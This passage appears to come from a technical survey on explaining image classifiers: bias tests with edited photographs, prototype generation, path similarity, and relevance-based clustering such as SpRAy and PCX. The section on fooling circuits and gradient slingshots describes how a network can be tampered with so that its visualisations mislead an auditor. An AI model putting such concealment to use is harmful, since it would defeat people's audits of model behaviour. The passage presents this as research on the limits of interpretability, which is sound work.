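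Even a reliable difference would not show that the network associates black people with the class, because the photographs also differ in jersey, pose and setting. Suppose half the photographs show organised games, with uniforms and an arena, and half show casual play. A black person appears in 80% of the game photographs and 26% of the others, or 53% overall. If the network recognised basketball by the uniforms and the arena, its prototypes would come mostly from organised games and its criticisms mostly from casual play. About 80% of the prototypes and 26% of the criticisms would then show a black person, close to the reported 78% and 20%, even though this network does not use skin colour.

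The paired photographs are meant to rule out such explanations, but they are not a controlled comparison. Two pictures of different people can look alike and still differ in jersey, lighting, crop or how visible the ball is. Stock and Cisse do not report how many pairs they tried, or whether they chose the pairs before seeing the network's predictions.

They conclude that images containing black people are prototypical of the class, which is a weaker claim than that skin colour causes the classification. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) nevertheless cite the paper in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* as evidence that networks easily base their predictions on skin tone.

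### Comparing distances across whole groups

A better test of the first half of the argument would use every photograph instead of a few extreme ones. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured adversarial distance in this way for different groups of images. They use the term *robustness bias* for cases in which one group lies significantly closer to the decision boundary, or farther from it, than the other images do. For a group P, they define

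I_P(τ) = (number of correctly classified images in P whose distance is greater than τ) / (number of images in P)

They then compare the area under this curve with the area for the other images. The area equals the group's average distance, with each misclassified image counted as zero, so it depends on accuracy as well as distance. If the correctly classified images in two groups have the same average distance, but the network's accuracy is 90% on the first group and 80% on the second, the second group's area is 11% smaller.

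Because attacks only give an upper limit on the true distance, Nanda and colleagues checked them on a simple linear classifier, for which they could calculate the distance exactly. They looked at 151 groups from five datasets, dividing images by class and, where possible, by gender or ethnicity. Each of two attacks matched the exact calculation for 125 groups on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest. A different method, which gives a lower limit on the distance, matched it for only 101. On five convolutional networks, the two attacks matched each other in 708 of 755 comparisons. Attacks are therefore a fairly reliable way to find the direction of a gap, but not a certain one.

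In one experiment, the networks predicted age from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Predictions for faces labelled "black" were less robust than the rest in every network, and those for faces labelled "asian" were more robust. The robustness of other groups varied across networks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed robustness gaps between groups after a single pass through the faces, whereas a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the gaps depend on the data, the network and pretraining.

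A difference in distance to the boundary therefore does not by itself show that the model associates black people with basketball. The faces labelled "black" were closer to the boundary in a task that had nothing to do with ethnicity, and photographs of black basketball players might be farther from it because of the lighting or the image quality. One way to check is to measure the same gap in other classes that contain people. If the gap appears in "basketball" but not in "volleyball", a general difference in image quality becomes a less likely explanation, though the uniforms and the arena could still account for the result.

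The gap is also a poor measure of whether efforts to remove a bias have worked. According to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), training a classifier to treat groups more equally can reduce the average distance to the boundary, so the distances may change even if the network still relies on the same spurious features.

### Changing one attribute

Testing whether skin colour is the cause requires a *counterfactual image*, a version of a photograph in which one attribute is different but everything that does not depend on it is unchanged. For a basketball photograph x, the counterfactual x′ would show the same player, jersey, pose, ball and court with a different skin tone. The effect on the logit is

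Δ(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

where f is the logit for "basketball". The tester would average Δ over many photographs, both lightening and darkening skin. Editing can itself affect the network, so some photographs should go through the same editing process without a change of skin tone. Changing only the jersey would show whether the jersey matters more.

Research on gender classification shows why such a test is necessary. An earlier study had found that commercial services misclassified darker-skinned women much more often than other people. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in an IBM service, which correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 98.5% of lighter-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues then changed the brightness of the skin in the photographs by two methods. Lightening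 the skin corrected the classification of only 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with one method and 9 with the other. They conclude that skin type is not the driver of the gap, but nine corrections are about a quarter of the errors, so skin tone may still explain part of it.

Hair length is an alternative explanation that fits the data but is probably wrong. The service was right for 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and only 75% of those with short hair, but other classifiers that saw only the face showed a similar gap. Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, together with makeup, cause the gap. An explanation based on skin colour, or on the jersey in the basketball photographs, could also fit the data well and still be wrong.

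*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary photographs with artificial faces that varied in selected attributes. Tests on the photographs suggested that gender classifiers were biased by gender and skin colour. Tests on the artificial faces pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair instead. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in the photographs.

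Controlled tests can also confirm suspected bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) used counterfactual images to show that a classifier trained on celebrity photographs was biased with respect to skin and hair colour. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used artificial faces and found that three face recognition models were less accurate on black and East Asian faces. The objections to the basketball study therefore do not settle whether its conclusion is true.

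### Recent tests with edited photographs

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on pairs of real and edited faces from the CelebA and LFW datasets. An image editor that follows written instructions changed features related to sex, such as facial hair and the jawline. The classifiers predicted whether a person had blond hair (CelebA) or was smiling (LFW), so the edit should not have affected their predictions. A network with ordinary training changed its prediction on 10.26% of the CelebA pairs and 18.06% of the LFW pairs.

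Five people reviewed the edited pairs and accepted only 230 of 720 for CelebA and 144 of 632 for LFW. Five others then checked the accepted pairs and found that hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in an average of 95.98% of cases for CelebA and 93.75% for LFW. If an edit removes a smile, the classifier should change its prediction, so editing errors may account for part of the measured effect. Editing also tended to remove makeup from women's faces, and the reviewers accepted such pairs, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of makeup from that of sex characteristics.

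Jung and colleagues also trained networks to give the same answer to both images of a pair. One such method reduced the share of changed answers to 2.53% on CelebA and 9.20% on LFW. But they also compared how often the network gave a particular answer to men and women with the same correct label, and the largest difference on the original photographs grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points on CelebA and from 7.66 to 8.74 on LFW. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with the edited features but don't change when those are edited, so a network can ignore the edited features and still rely on hair length. Similarly, a network might pass a skin-tone test on basketball photographs and still recognise the sport more often when the players are black, because it relies on their uniforms.

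In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict where a photograph was taken. They inserted people of seven racial categories, varying in gender and clothing, into 329 photographs. One system, GeoCLIP, placed 81.9% of the original photographs within 2,500 km of the correct location, but only 55.3% of the edited ones.

Part of this loss does not depend on the person's appearance, because an inserted person covers some of the scene and the editor may alter the background. Niccoli and colleagues therefore blacked out the person in each edited photograph and the same area in the original. Accuracy was then 72.7% on the edited photographs and 73.4% on the originals. Covering part of the scene accounts for 8.5 of the 26.6 points lost, and changes to the background account for 0.7. Blurring the faces showed that they account for about 8.4 points. The remaining 9.0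 come from other features of the person, such as clothing, pose and skin outside the face.

These figures measure the effect of adding a person, not the effect of that person's race. The direction of the errors is more direct evidence. When GeoCLIP had placed the original photograph outside the region associated with the inserted person's race, the insertion moved its prediction into that region 29.3% of the time. Attributing this to race would require knowing how often inserting people of other races moves predictions into the same region. Clothes stereotypically associated with the person's race reduced accuracy by another 15.5 points for black people, but hardly changed it for Middle Eastern people. The editor may also add such clothes without being told to, in which case a comparison between races would partly measure the effect of clothes.

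### How image editing fails

Unrequested changes are common. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that edits to one attribute often also alter clothing, background or lighting. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three editing models 84 portraits and 20 instructions, for example to show the person as a cleaner or an athlete. No instruction mentioned skin tone, but skin became lighter in 62–71% of the edited portraits, depending on the model. The share was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and black people and 44% for white people.

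Seo and colleagues obtained these percentages from two AI models that rated the images. Human raters saw the same general pattern but much less lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change, the human averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models on the same images. Even a small shift matters in a controlled test, because if an editor lightens a player's skin while changing the jersey, the tester cannot tell which change affected the network.

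Editing only part of the image creates a different problem, because the edited part may not match the rest. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), the editing instructions allow changes to the face and hairstyle but not to the body, clothing or background. The paper acknowledges that the edited face may then not match the body in apparent gender. In a basketball photograph, the arms and legs would also keep their original skin tone, and the mismatch might affect the network's prediction.

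*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) reports a more basic objection from other researchers, who argue that one cannot switch a person's race or gender while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. This objection applies less to skin tone, which has a clear visual meaning, so a careful edit could test whether the network relies on it. But even if the edit had no effect, the network might still treat black and white players differently, because it could respond to their hair, facial features or clothing.

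## Prototypes generated from the network itself

*Feature visualisation* builds an image from scratch to produce a strong response in a chosen part of the network, such as the logit for "otter". The image should contain whatever raises that logit most, whether that is fur or water. With a photograph from a dataset, a viewer can't tell which parts affect the network's response, because the photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera.

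### Climbing the gradient of a logit

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. It calculates how the logit fₖ changes with each pixel value, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the logit, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∇fₖ(x)

Here η is the step size and ∇fₖ(x) is the gradient. The network's weights stay fixed. An adversarial attack also follows a gradient, but it starts from a photograph and keeps the total change small.

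Without further constraints, the result still looks like noise to a person, even if the network confidently assigns it to the class. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the rapid pixel-to-pixel changes in such images to those in adversarial examples. Both occur because small changes to many pixel values can add up to a very high logit without forming an object.

*Regularisation* steers the search towards images that people might recognise. *SALVE* (2025) describes a typical method, which penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at every step. Suppose two rows of pixels, 1 0 1 0 1 0 and 0 0 0 1 1 1, raise the logit equally. The differences between neighbours add up to 5 in the first row and 1 in the second, so the penalty favours the second. Shifting the first row by one pixel changes every value, giving 0 1 0 1 0 1, which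 probably destroys its effect. The same shift changes only one pixel in the second row. The random transformations therefore favour patterns coarse enough to keep their effect when shifted.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, adapted feature visualisation to produce prototypes of whole classes. Their method has five steps.

1. Fill a 224 by 224 colour image with random values.
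2. Adjust the image until the network considers every class about equally likely, so that no class has a head start.
3. Apply a random affine transformation, which resizes the image by up to 30%, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width and height.
4. Calculate the loss L(x) = −fₖ(T(x)) + H(x), where T is the transformation and H is a high-frequency penalty that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.
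5. Change the pixels to reduce the loss, then return to step 3. The optimisation takes 512 steps.

The standard method, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, also uses random transformations. But it has no separate high-frequency penalty, and it adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image rather than adjusting the pixels directly.

Tagade and Rumbelow warn that careless regularisation can produce attractive images that contain little information about the network. They therefore tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class, and kept the one whose prototype had the effect on the network closest to that of real goldfish photographs.

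### Path similarity

The measure they used for this, *path similarity*, comes from *Don't trust your eyes*, a critique of feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue there that if a visualisation explains how a network processes photographs, a generated cat should activate much the same units as a photographed cat. For each layer, path similarity ranks the units by how strongly each of two images activates them and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

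Geirhos and colleagues tested standard visualisations of the classes in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, the visualisations resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of other classes did. Their similarity to photographs of their own class rose only in the last third.

Tagade and Rumbelow generated prototypes for eleven random ImageNet classes and compared them with the average activations of 100 photographs per class. The table gives the mean correlation over all layers.

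| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes score higher than real photographs of the class, though the lead of 0.04 on ResNet-18 is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.05 to 0.06. A prototype can score higher than real photographs because each photograph has peculiarities that an average smooths out. The lead over the standard method is much larger. For the three classes that Tagade and Rumbelow illustrate, the standard images scored 0.22 to 0.33 on ResNet-18, and the new prototypes scored 0.53 to 0.61.

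The formal criterion requires the prototype to be at least as close to the class average as any single photograph is, in every layer. The reported counts use a weaker test, which compares the prototypes with the average result for photographs instead of the closest photograph. By rank correlation, the prototypes passed this test in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1. By the sum of the absolute differences in activation, they passed in 55 of 67 and 150 of 223.

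The method was tuned on goldfish, which is not one of the eleven classes, so the tuning does not make the test circular. But the method partly targets the measure used to evaluate it. A high score is also weak evidence of whether a feature is core or spurious. If most otter photographs contain water, units that respond to water will be active in the class average whether or not they affect the otter logit, so a prototype full of water could score well.

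### Predicting mistakes with gowns and mortarboards

A stricter test of a prototype is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. Tagade and Rumbelow made two predictions about ResNet-18. Its prototype for "academic gown" prominently shows a light-skinned face, so they expected the network to recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, shows a much fainter face, so they expected the network to mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was in the picture. They tested both predictions on photographs from the internet, and made sure no gowns were visible in the pictures of mortarboards with faces.

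| Photographs | Correct | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both results go in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the gown prediction is weak. The paper states that each set of gown photographs had 50 images, but 72.5% of 50 is 36.25, which is not a whole number. The smallest set that fits the percentage has 40 photographs, with 29 classified correctly. If the other set also had 40, the network classified 24 of them correctly, and the difference is only five photographs. That is about 1.2 standard errors, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in four.

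The mortarboard result is stronger. The paper does not give the size of these sets, and neither percentage is possible with 50 photographs. Sets of 39 and 44 would match the percentages, and the gap would then be about 2.7 standard errors. The probability of "academic gown" also rose, as predicted. But photographs with a face may also show the cap smaller or from a different angle, so adding a face to the same mortarboard photographs would be a more direct test.

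Tagade and Rumbelow do not explain how they chose these two classes out of 1,000. They also do not report whether they made other predictions that failed, or whether the light-skinned face reappears when the optimisation starts from different noise. They found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the ImageNet training pictures, so someone looking through those pictures could have made the same prediction about gowns. Prototypes would be most useful where the training pictures are unavailable.

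### Fooling circuits

Geirhos and colleagues show that a network can behave normally on photographs while its visualisations show something unrelated. They do this with a *fooling circuit*, a small group of units added to the network. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A further unit, E, is trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. The circuit combines them as follows:

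B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and k is a large constant, say 100. If a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1, then B is 0, C is 8, and the new output A is 8, the same as F. For a generated image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Visualising the "feather" output A therefore follows the gradient of the donut unit. E can easily separate generated images from photographs, because feature visualisation starts from noise and its images look unlike photographs at every step.

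Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to give every class in InceptionV1 the visualisation of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique needs no classifier like E. It adds units that stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that visualisations usually cause. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing its accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) achieves a similar effect by fine-tuning the network on the kinds of image that the optimisation passes through, so that the optimisation ends at a picture the attacker has chosen.

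All of these techniques require someone to tamper with the network. Such tampering is a concern if a regulator uses visualisations to audit a company's model, but it doesn't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong. The evidence about ordinary networks is the low path similarity of the standard method.

### What a visualisation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on predicting a unit's activation from its extreme images. Suppose a person knows which images produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, and knows the two values, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about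 whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Many functions share the same extremes. For example, two functions of a single pixel value between 0 and 1 could both be 0 when the pixel is 0 and 1 when it is 1. One climbs to 0.99 almost immediately, while the other stays below 0.01 until just before the end. Their visualisations are identical, but halfway along, their values differ by more than 0.98. In the same way, two networks could have the same prototype of an otter in water, although one responds only when the otter is present and the other responds to water alone.

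Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test picture and differ on a future one. This is true, but a test set offers a statistical guarantee for pictures from the same source. An accuracy measured on 50,000 random pictures is almost always within half a percentage point of the true value. Prototypes offer no comparable guarantee about the network's behaviour on photographs. However, the proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead people about trained networks.

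Their high path similarity scores answer the complaint about unnatural activations, though Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. Tagade and Rumbelow also acknowledge that they do not address fooling circuits. Path similarity should expose a crude swap, since a donut does not activate a network the way photographs of feathers do, but it might miss a subtler one. For example, a company trying to hide its network's reliance on water could steer the otter prototype towards an otter on a plain background, which might still score well.

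A single prototype can leave out a feature even without tampering, because one strong pattern may be enough to raise the logit. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which tested Prototype Generation on networks with planted flaws, suggests generating more images at once and rewarding differences between them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations alongside real photographs to explore a network, rather than to confirm a claim about it.

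### Matching real photographs inside the network

Standard visualisations of larger networks often fill up with repeated patterns. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by making the generated image's activations resemble those of real photographs, instead of aiming for a high activation. For each class, VITAL records the activations of 50 random training photographs in several layers. It sorts each filter's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists across the photographs. It then adjusts the generated image until its own sorted activations match these averages.

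Suppose a filter responds to eyes, and its sorted activations at four positions, averaged over photographs, are 0, 1, 2 and 8. A generated image covered in eyes might produce 7, 8, 9 and 10. Matching the photographs means keeping only one activation high, which requires removing most of the eyes.

The resulting images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text, to classify VITAL's images from a ResNet-50, and it identified the correct class for 66.6% of them. It did so for 69.1% of real photographs and for at most 29.9% of the images from the earlier methods they tested, which did not include Prototype Generation. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the class names.

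An image can be easy to recognise without being faithful to the network. VITAL uses no generative model, but the photographs it relies on can introduce irrelevant content. For example, VITAL will tend to reproduce the activations that feeders cause in pictures of hummingbirds, even if the units that respond to feeders have no weight in the hummingbird logit.

A variant of VITAL reduces this problem by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the chosen output. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this variant shows only the cap and the colour of the spore print. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between images that people understand and images that reflect the network's reasoning. Their main results for classes use the version without these estimates, but the variant is better suited to finding spurious features, even if the whole mushroom is easier to recognise.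 Applied to individual units, the variant has already produced one candidate spurious feature, because some of the units that matter most for "pineapple" respond to collections of fruit.

### Prototypes drawn by a generative model

A model trained to generate realistic images can make prototypes look like photographs, but it may add things that the classifier never learned. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which these additions can hide a spurious feature. An earlier method searched for prototypes among the images that a particular generator could produce. For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, an older convolutional network, it produced images of bees, while the paper's own method, DiffExplainer, produced images of flowers without any bees.

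DiffExplainer uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image that fits a text prompt. It keeps the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and adjusts part of the prompt to maximize the classifier's probability for the class. The adjusted part is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any real word. Each step uses new noise, so the finished prompt should work for many images.

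The diffusion model's learned associations alone don't easily explain the flowers, because those associations would not lead it to omit the bee. Other details are harder to attribute to the classifier. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer generated dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. The diffusion model has probably learned that sled dogs appear in snowy forests, so it may add trees even if they don't affect the classifier.

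Such additions can mislead a program that interprets the images. Pennisi and colleagues generated images for the five most important features of each of 90 ImageNet classes and used a segmentation model to find the object in them. If the object took up too little of the image, they counted the feature as spurious. For animals, their results agreed with Singla and Feizi's human labels in over 80% of cases when people had judged all five of a class's features to be spurious or all five to be core. Agreement fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture of the two. They attribute the disagreement to the human labels, but the generator could also be responsible. If a feature responds to rocks and the generator adds a marmot to the image, the program will count the feature as core.

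Later methods steer the generator in other ways. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the prompt to real words so that people can read it. In a study of 100 people, participants preferred DEXTER's images for conveying meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour. *UNBOX* (2026) also searches for readable prompts but needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that prompts are an information bottleneck because some visual features are hard to put into words.

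*DiG-IN* (2023) directly adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise and the numbers that condition it, instead of searching for a prompt. It can also generate images on which two classifiers disagree. This is a useful control because both classifiers receive the same image, so the generator cannot be the cause of the disagreement.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses the text-to-image model FLUX to generate prototypes for the features inside a classifier. A single channel often responds to several things, so ProDG first rotates the activation vector φ into a new vector z = Uφ, which has the same length but may separate the features better. It then looks for images with high *purity*, which is a channel's activation divided by the length of the whole vector, measured at the position where that channel is most active. If only two channels are active, with values of 3 and 4, the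 vector has length 5 and the purity of the second channel is 4/5 = 0.8. A rotation that turns these values into 0 and 5 raises the purity to 1. ProDG alternates between improving the rotation and improving the prompts.

Multiplying the classifier's weights W by the inverse rotation Uᵀ leaves every logit unchanged, because (WUᵀ)(Uφ) = Wφ. Borycki and colleagues present this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it applies only to the classifier's answers, not to the images that FLUX draws. Each prompt starts from a class name, and a penalty keeps it from moving far. A channel that responds to bird feeders might therefore receive a prototype of a hummingbird at a feeder. In their user study, participants distinguished explanations based on strongly activated class names from those based on random ones 73% of the time, which they could have done just by recognising the right kind of object. Borycki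 and colleagues acknowledge that the generative model introduces bias, but they discuss it as a difficulty with drawing unfamiliar concepts.

Zhou and colleagues offer a formula that makes the generator's contribution explicit. They define the ideal set of visualisations as a distribution q that departs as little as possible from the distribution p of natural images while reaching a given average activation:

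q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

Here s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly it influences the images. Zhou and colleagues apply this to features inside the vision model DINOv3, but s could also be a class logit. In practice a generative model stands in for p, so setting β to 0 shows what that model generates without the classifier.

Suppose 10% of those images contain flowers. If flowers raise the "bee" logit by 2 and everything else stays the same, setting β to 1 multiplies the odds of flowers by e², or about 7.4, raising their share to 45%. But the share would also rise if the classifier responded only to bees and the generator tended to draw bees on flowers. Telling these cases apart requires removing the flowers from the generated images and measuring the logit again.

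## Prototypes that show how a network combines features

Some methods summarise how much each feature contributed to the network's answer, because a typical image of an otter in a river shows fur and water but not how much each one contributed. These methods calculate how much each feature added to the class logit in many photographs of a class, then group photographs with similar contributions. If fur contributes most in one group of otter photographs and water in another, the network has more than one way of reaching the same answer, and it is worth testing whether its use of water is a shortcut.

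### Dividing a logit among features

Contributions are easy to calculate in the last layer because the logit is the sum of the terms wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) and a constant, and each term is the contribution of one unit. Suppose a photograph of a drake gives a feather unit a value of 3 and a water unit a value of 5, and their weights for "drake" are 2 and 0.8. The feather unit then contributes 6 to the logit and the water unit contributes 4, although the water unit is more active.

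*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) extends this calculation to earlier layers. It takes the contribution of a unit, its *relevance*, and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all the units that feed j. If the water unit has a relevance of 4 and its inputs sum to 5, with 4 from a ripple unit and 1 from a unit for blue, then the ripple unit receives a relevance of 3.2 and the unit for blue receives 0.8. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the constants. The relevances at the pixels form a heatmap.

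The relevance of a unit in the last layer equals the amount the logit would drop if that unit were switched off. In earlier layers this is only approximate, because switching off one unit can change whether later units respond. Relevance is therefore a closer measure of the network's reliance on a feature than activation is, but confirming that reliance still requires changing the feature.

### Clustering heatmaps

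*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image, and usually shrink it to save time and reduce noise.
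2. Calculate the similarity of each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, for example with the same kind of kernel as in MMD-critic, and enter the values in a matrix S.
3. Form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row sums of S on its diagonal. Find the smallest eigenvalues of L.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues below the gap suggests the number of groups, and their eigenvectors give each heatmap a few coordinates that an ordinary clustering algorithm can use.

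Suppose two heatmaps highlight a horse and two others highlight a caption in the corner. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and to the other heatmap of the same feature, and 0.1 to the remaining two. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues correctly suggests two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that doesn't use a neural network. One cluster of heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. Two more highlighted a source tag, a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Editing photographs confirmed that the model relied on the tag. Cutting it out weakened the classification, and adding it to a photograph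 of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

A person looking at single heatmaps could also have noticed the tag, so the result for a convolutional network is better evidence that clustering helps. Its heatmaps for "aeroplane" formed distinct groups, one of which highlighted the padding added to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

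Heatmaps show where relevance lies, so SpRAy works best when a spurious feature always appears in the same place. It split the source tag into two strategies, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs. Heatmaps of a bird feeder that could hang anywhere in the picture might not form a group. This is less of a problem with brain scans, because each structure lies in roughly the same place in every scan. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on such scans and averaged the heatmaps within each group.

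The user must also decide how many groups to form, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets in which a spurious feature correlated with the class. In most of these datasets, the rarest combination of class and feature appeared in only 8 of the 800 training images. They found that SpRAy struggled with this imbalance and with complex features such as a person's gender, which depends on many details of the face. This is a serious weakness because the rare images that lack the usual spurious feature are often the ones that reveal a shortcut.

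### Clustering concepts instead of pixels

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) clusters the relevances of units inside the network, so a feature's position in the picture matters less. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), has five steps.

1. Choose a layer and treat each of its units as a concept. PCX can also use directions that combine several units, but Dreyer and colleagues use single units.
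2. For each training image of a class, calculate the relevance of every unit to the class logit and add it up over all positions in the image. Divide the results by the sum of their absolute values, so that they read as percentages.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists of percentages. This model describes the class as several clouds of points, each with its own centre μᵢ, spread Σᵢ and share λᵢ of the images:

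   p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

   where ν is the list for one image and N is the normal distribution.
4. Take each centre as a prototype. It is a list of relevances, so PCX illustrates it with the training images closest to it.
5. Illustrate each important unit with cropped parts of the images in which it was most relevant, so that a person can give it a name.

Suppose that for swimming otters, fur receives 55% of the relevance, water 40% and rock 5%, while for otters on land the figures are 75%, 5% and 20%. If nine in ten otters are swimming, a single prototype would average these to 57% fur, 36.5% water and 6.5% rock. It would barely reflect the otters on land, whereas two prototypes would show both groups.

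PCX can then compare a new prediction with the prototypes. If the relevances for a new photograph are 30%, 65% and 5%, the difference from the swimming prototype is −25, +25 and 0 points, so the network used water more than usual and fur less. The likelihood p(ν) summarises how unusual the combination is, given how much each concept normally varies. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, a network correctly classified an ostrich behind a fence, but PCX gave the prediction a low likelihood. The comparison showed that fence units had contributed strongly to the answer and head-shape units less than usual.

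However, a low likelihood does not identify a shortcut. If a network relies on water to recognise otters, its typical otter predictions use water, so the prototype will include this spurious feature and PCX will flag otters on land. Dreyer and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend studying typical predictions as well as outliers.

### Cats in buckets

Dreyer and colleagues used PCX to compute eight prototypes for the ImageNet class "bucket" in VGG-16, a convolutional network. One prototype differs from the rest because units that respond to cats have high relevance, and its example images show cats in buckets. Another prototype's example images carry a watermark with Chinese characters.

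The relevances show that the activity of the cat units increased the "bucket" logit. MMD-critic might also have selected a cat in a bucket, but that would only have shown that such photographs exist. The relevances do not show that the cat is a harmful spurious feature in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues, because all of these images may contain a bucket. Testing for harm would require photographs of cats without buckets.

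The evidence about the watermark is weaker. Dreyer and colleagues point it out on the "bucket" images but do not say that it contributed to the logit. They do say that it contributed for "carton", where a unit that responds to the watermark is the most characteristic of the class prototype. Even there, the description of the units is uncertain. One unit relevant to cartons responds to thin lines, such as spider webs, and Dreyer and colleagues suspect that either the lettering on the boxes or the watermark triggers it. Unlike the watermark, which belongs to the photograph, lettering is part of many cartons. Adding the watermark to pictures of other objects would show whether it raises the "carton" logit by itself.

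The number of prototypes also affects what a person sees. The "carton" class contains photographs of cats sitting in boxes. These photographs appear as a cluster of outliers when there are few prototypes, and get their own prototype when there are more. A user who asks for a single prototype and ignores the outliers would miss the cat photographs.

PCX also revealed problems that are hard to find by browsing the dataset. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype relies on units that respond to uniforms. Its example images show no helmets because random cropping during training cut off the soldiers' heads, a problem that is not visible in the original photographs. In the class "Windsor tie", many training images are blurred, and a unit that responds to blur contributes to the logit. When Dreyer and colleagues gave the network a blurred image from an unrelated dataset,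 it classified the image as "Windsor tie".

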